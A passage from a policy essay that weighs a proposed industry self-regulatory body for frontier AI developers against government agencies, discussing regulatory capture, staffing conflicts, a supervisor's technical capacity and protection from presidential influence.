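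OpenAI disputes their account. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details. OpenAI may be right, and a company can fairly dismiss safety staff who mishandle secrets. But current employees can't easily tell what the company allows, and an engineer unsure of the rules might avoid talking to an evaluator at all.

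An AI statute could give the body its own right to examine records and interview staff. FINRA offers the best support for this, since it can bar people who refuse to hand over documents or testify. The law could also forbid retaliation against employees who cooperate and let the supervisor settle disputes over redactions. Thomas would let the SRO license safety officers, giving them a credential they could take to another employer.

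These powers would help less if the body did not know what to ask for. They would also give its staff access to the secrets of six competitors, any of which might later want to hire them.

### A small pool of experts

Thomas would pay the permanent staff well and have them report to the board. Developers would lend engineers to the committees that draft rules, to keep the committees' knowledge up to date. INPO, the nuclear industry's evaluator, has relied on loaned staff for decades, which supports this approach. But a loaned engineer would usually go back to one of about six employers, and might hesitate to criticize a future manager. The body could bar these engineers from cases involving their own company or its investors, though that could leave it short of people who understand the technology.

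The three companies planning the new standards authority have already run into this shortage. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, names two possible scientific advisers. Beth Barnes founded and runs METR, which assesses these companies' models. Paul Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, the obvious choice for government supervisor. The companies had not yet approached everyone on their list. METR also gets free access to several developers' models for its research, so even an independent evaluator has reasons to stay on good terms with the developers.

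A public body can have similar conflicts of interest, even when it pays its leaders from public funds. In a letter published by the House of Commons (2026), the chair of its science committee, Chi Onwurah, objected to Matt Clifford's plan to keep chairing ARIA, a British government research agency, while taking a senior role at Anthropic. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it. The comparison is only partial because ARIA funds research and does not regulate Anthropic.

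### When the supervisor cannot check the work

Suppose the private body tells its supervisor that a new model has passed a test of whether it would help someone make a bioweapon. An official without technical training could check that the form was complete but couldn't judge whether the test was hard enough. The official might approve whatever the body recommended or delay the release out of caution. Either decision could satisfy the courts without giving the public an informed second opinion.

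Some people working on the companies' planned authority share Kevin Frazier's doubts about the government's technical capacity. 李 reports that they think CAISI may lack the resources for the growing amount of testing and want the authority to add its own tests. They have not settled how CAISI and the authority would divide the work.

The supervisor would need enough engineers and computing power to repeat a sample of the private body's tests and to investigate a major incident itself. FERC could order the standards for solar farms and batteries because its staff understood the problem. An AI supervisor would have to compete for staff with companies that pay several times a civil servant's salary. Part of the levy could pay for specialists, but then the supervisor would also depend on money from the industry.

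Congress could check on both bodies by giving the arrangement an expiry date. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece by Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, suggests five years. The body would then have to show that it had improved security without becoming a cartel for the largest laboratories, and lawmakers would vote on renewing it. The vote would give critics a chance to fix or close a weak body, but developers could also use the deadline to bargain for softer rules.

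### Rules that hurt smaller rivals

A captured regulator can be strict, because large companies may support an expensive rule if it takes a larger share of their smaller competitors' revenue. Suppose every frontier developer had to keep a security team on duty day and night, at a cost of $20 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, but 10% for one with sales of $200 million. The rule might still be necessary, since a small developer can also lose control of a dangerous model. But the large companies should not be the only ones deciding how much security is enough.

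Thomas sees an advantage in rivalry because rules affect each developer differently, so at least one will usually want the SRO to enforce any given rule. This could make it harder for all six to agree to do nothing. It could also lead companies to use complaints to hurt rivals, as dealers did in the 1990s when they pressed the NASD to pursue brokers who threatened their profits.

李 reports that the planned standards authority would choose the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, and that it was not expected to include Meta or many open-source developers at first. Some people in the industry already fear that it could create a barrier for open-source competitors, which might later have to follow standards they had little part in writing.

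Hoefer, like Thomas, wants to keep members from setting the threshold for membership. Letting the supervisor set it is sensible, provided the supervisor can tell when the SRO's technical advice favors incumbents. Small developers could also elect their own governors, as small firms do at FINRA. With six developers, though, a size category might contain only one company, which would choose that category's governor alone.

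### Protection from the president

Since Trump v. Slaughter, a president could also influence the supervisor's decisions to help a favored developer. This would be a regulatory failure even if no company had asked for it.

Thomas would give governors staggered terms of more than four years and let only the board remove them. The supervisor could veto new governors but would not need to confirm them. When changing a rule, the supervisor would have to give reasons and stay within the SRO's legal remit, and courts could review disputes. These limits have some support in the horse-racing cases, where judges accepted private directors whom the president had not appointed.

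The same protections would make a captured board harder to replace, because a responsible supervisor could not simply dismiss public governors who became too close to the companies. Congress could let the supervisor remove a governor for proven misconduct after a public hearing, subject to appeal in court. A president could still abuse that power, but would have to do it openly and defend the reasons before a judge.

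### Do government agencies do better?

Supporters of self-regulation reply that industries capture government agencies too. George Stigler made the classic argument in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, using examples such as state limits on truck weights and occupational licensing. If that is right, replacing an SRO with an agency would not eliminate capture.

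*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) supports part of this reply with evidence from American banks that federal and state supervisors examined in turn. Federal supervisors lowered the same banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and the states' leniency was associated with more bank failures. Both kinds of supervisor were public agencies applying the same rules, so public status alone did not make them equally strict.

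The economists linked the difference to the states' concern for their local economies and, to some extent, to their smaller resources. They found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they wanted industry jobs. This suggests that barring an AI body's staff from taking jobs in the industry would not be enough to prevent capture. A regulator that oversaw only six companies might come to care about their success much as a state supervisor cares about its local banks. This could happen to a specialized agency as well as an SRO.

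An agency that lacks experts can also delegate work back to the companies it regulates. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied on Boeing employees for much of the certification of the 737 Max. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators found serious weaknesses in how the agency oversaw the work it delegated. An AI regulator modelled on the FAA could make the same mistake if only the developers knew how to test their models.

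Still, the reply doesn't show that SROs and agencies are equally easy to capture. In *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (2005), DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty modelled an SRO that polices fraud on behalf of its members. It investigates less often than customers would want, because weak enforcement lets the members earn more. When the government threatens to enforce the rules itself, the SRO investigates more often, but only enough to keep the government from stepping in. This is a mathematical model, not a comparison of real regulators, and its SRO has no public governors. But it supports Steele's view that SROs can fill a narrow role without replacing public oversight.

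In the model, the threat works only if the government can carry it out. An AI supervisor without engineers could not credibly threaten to run the tests itself, because the developers would know it lacked the staff.
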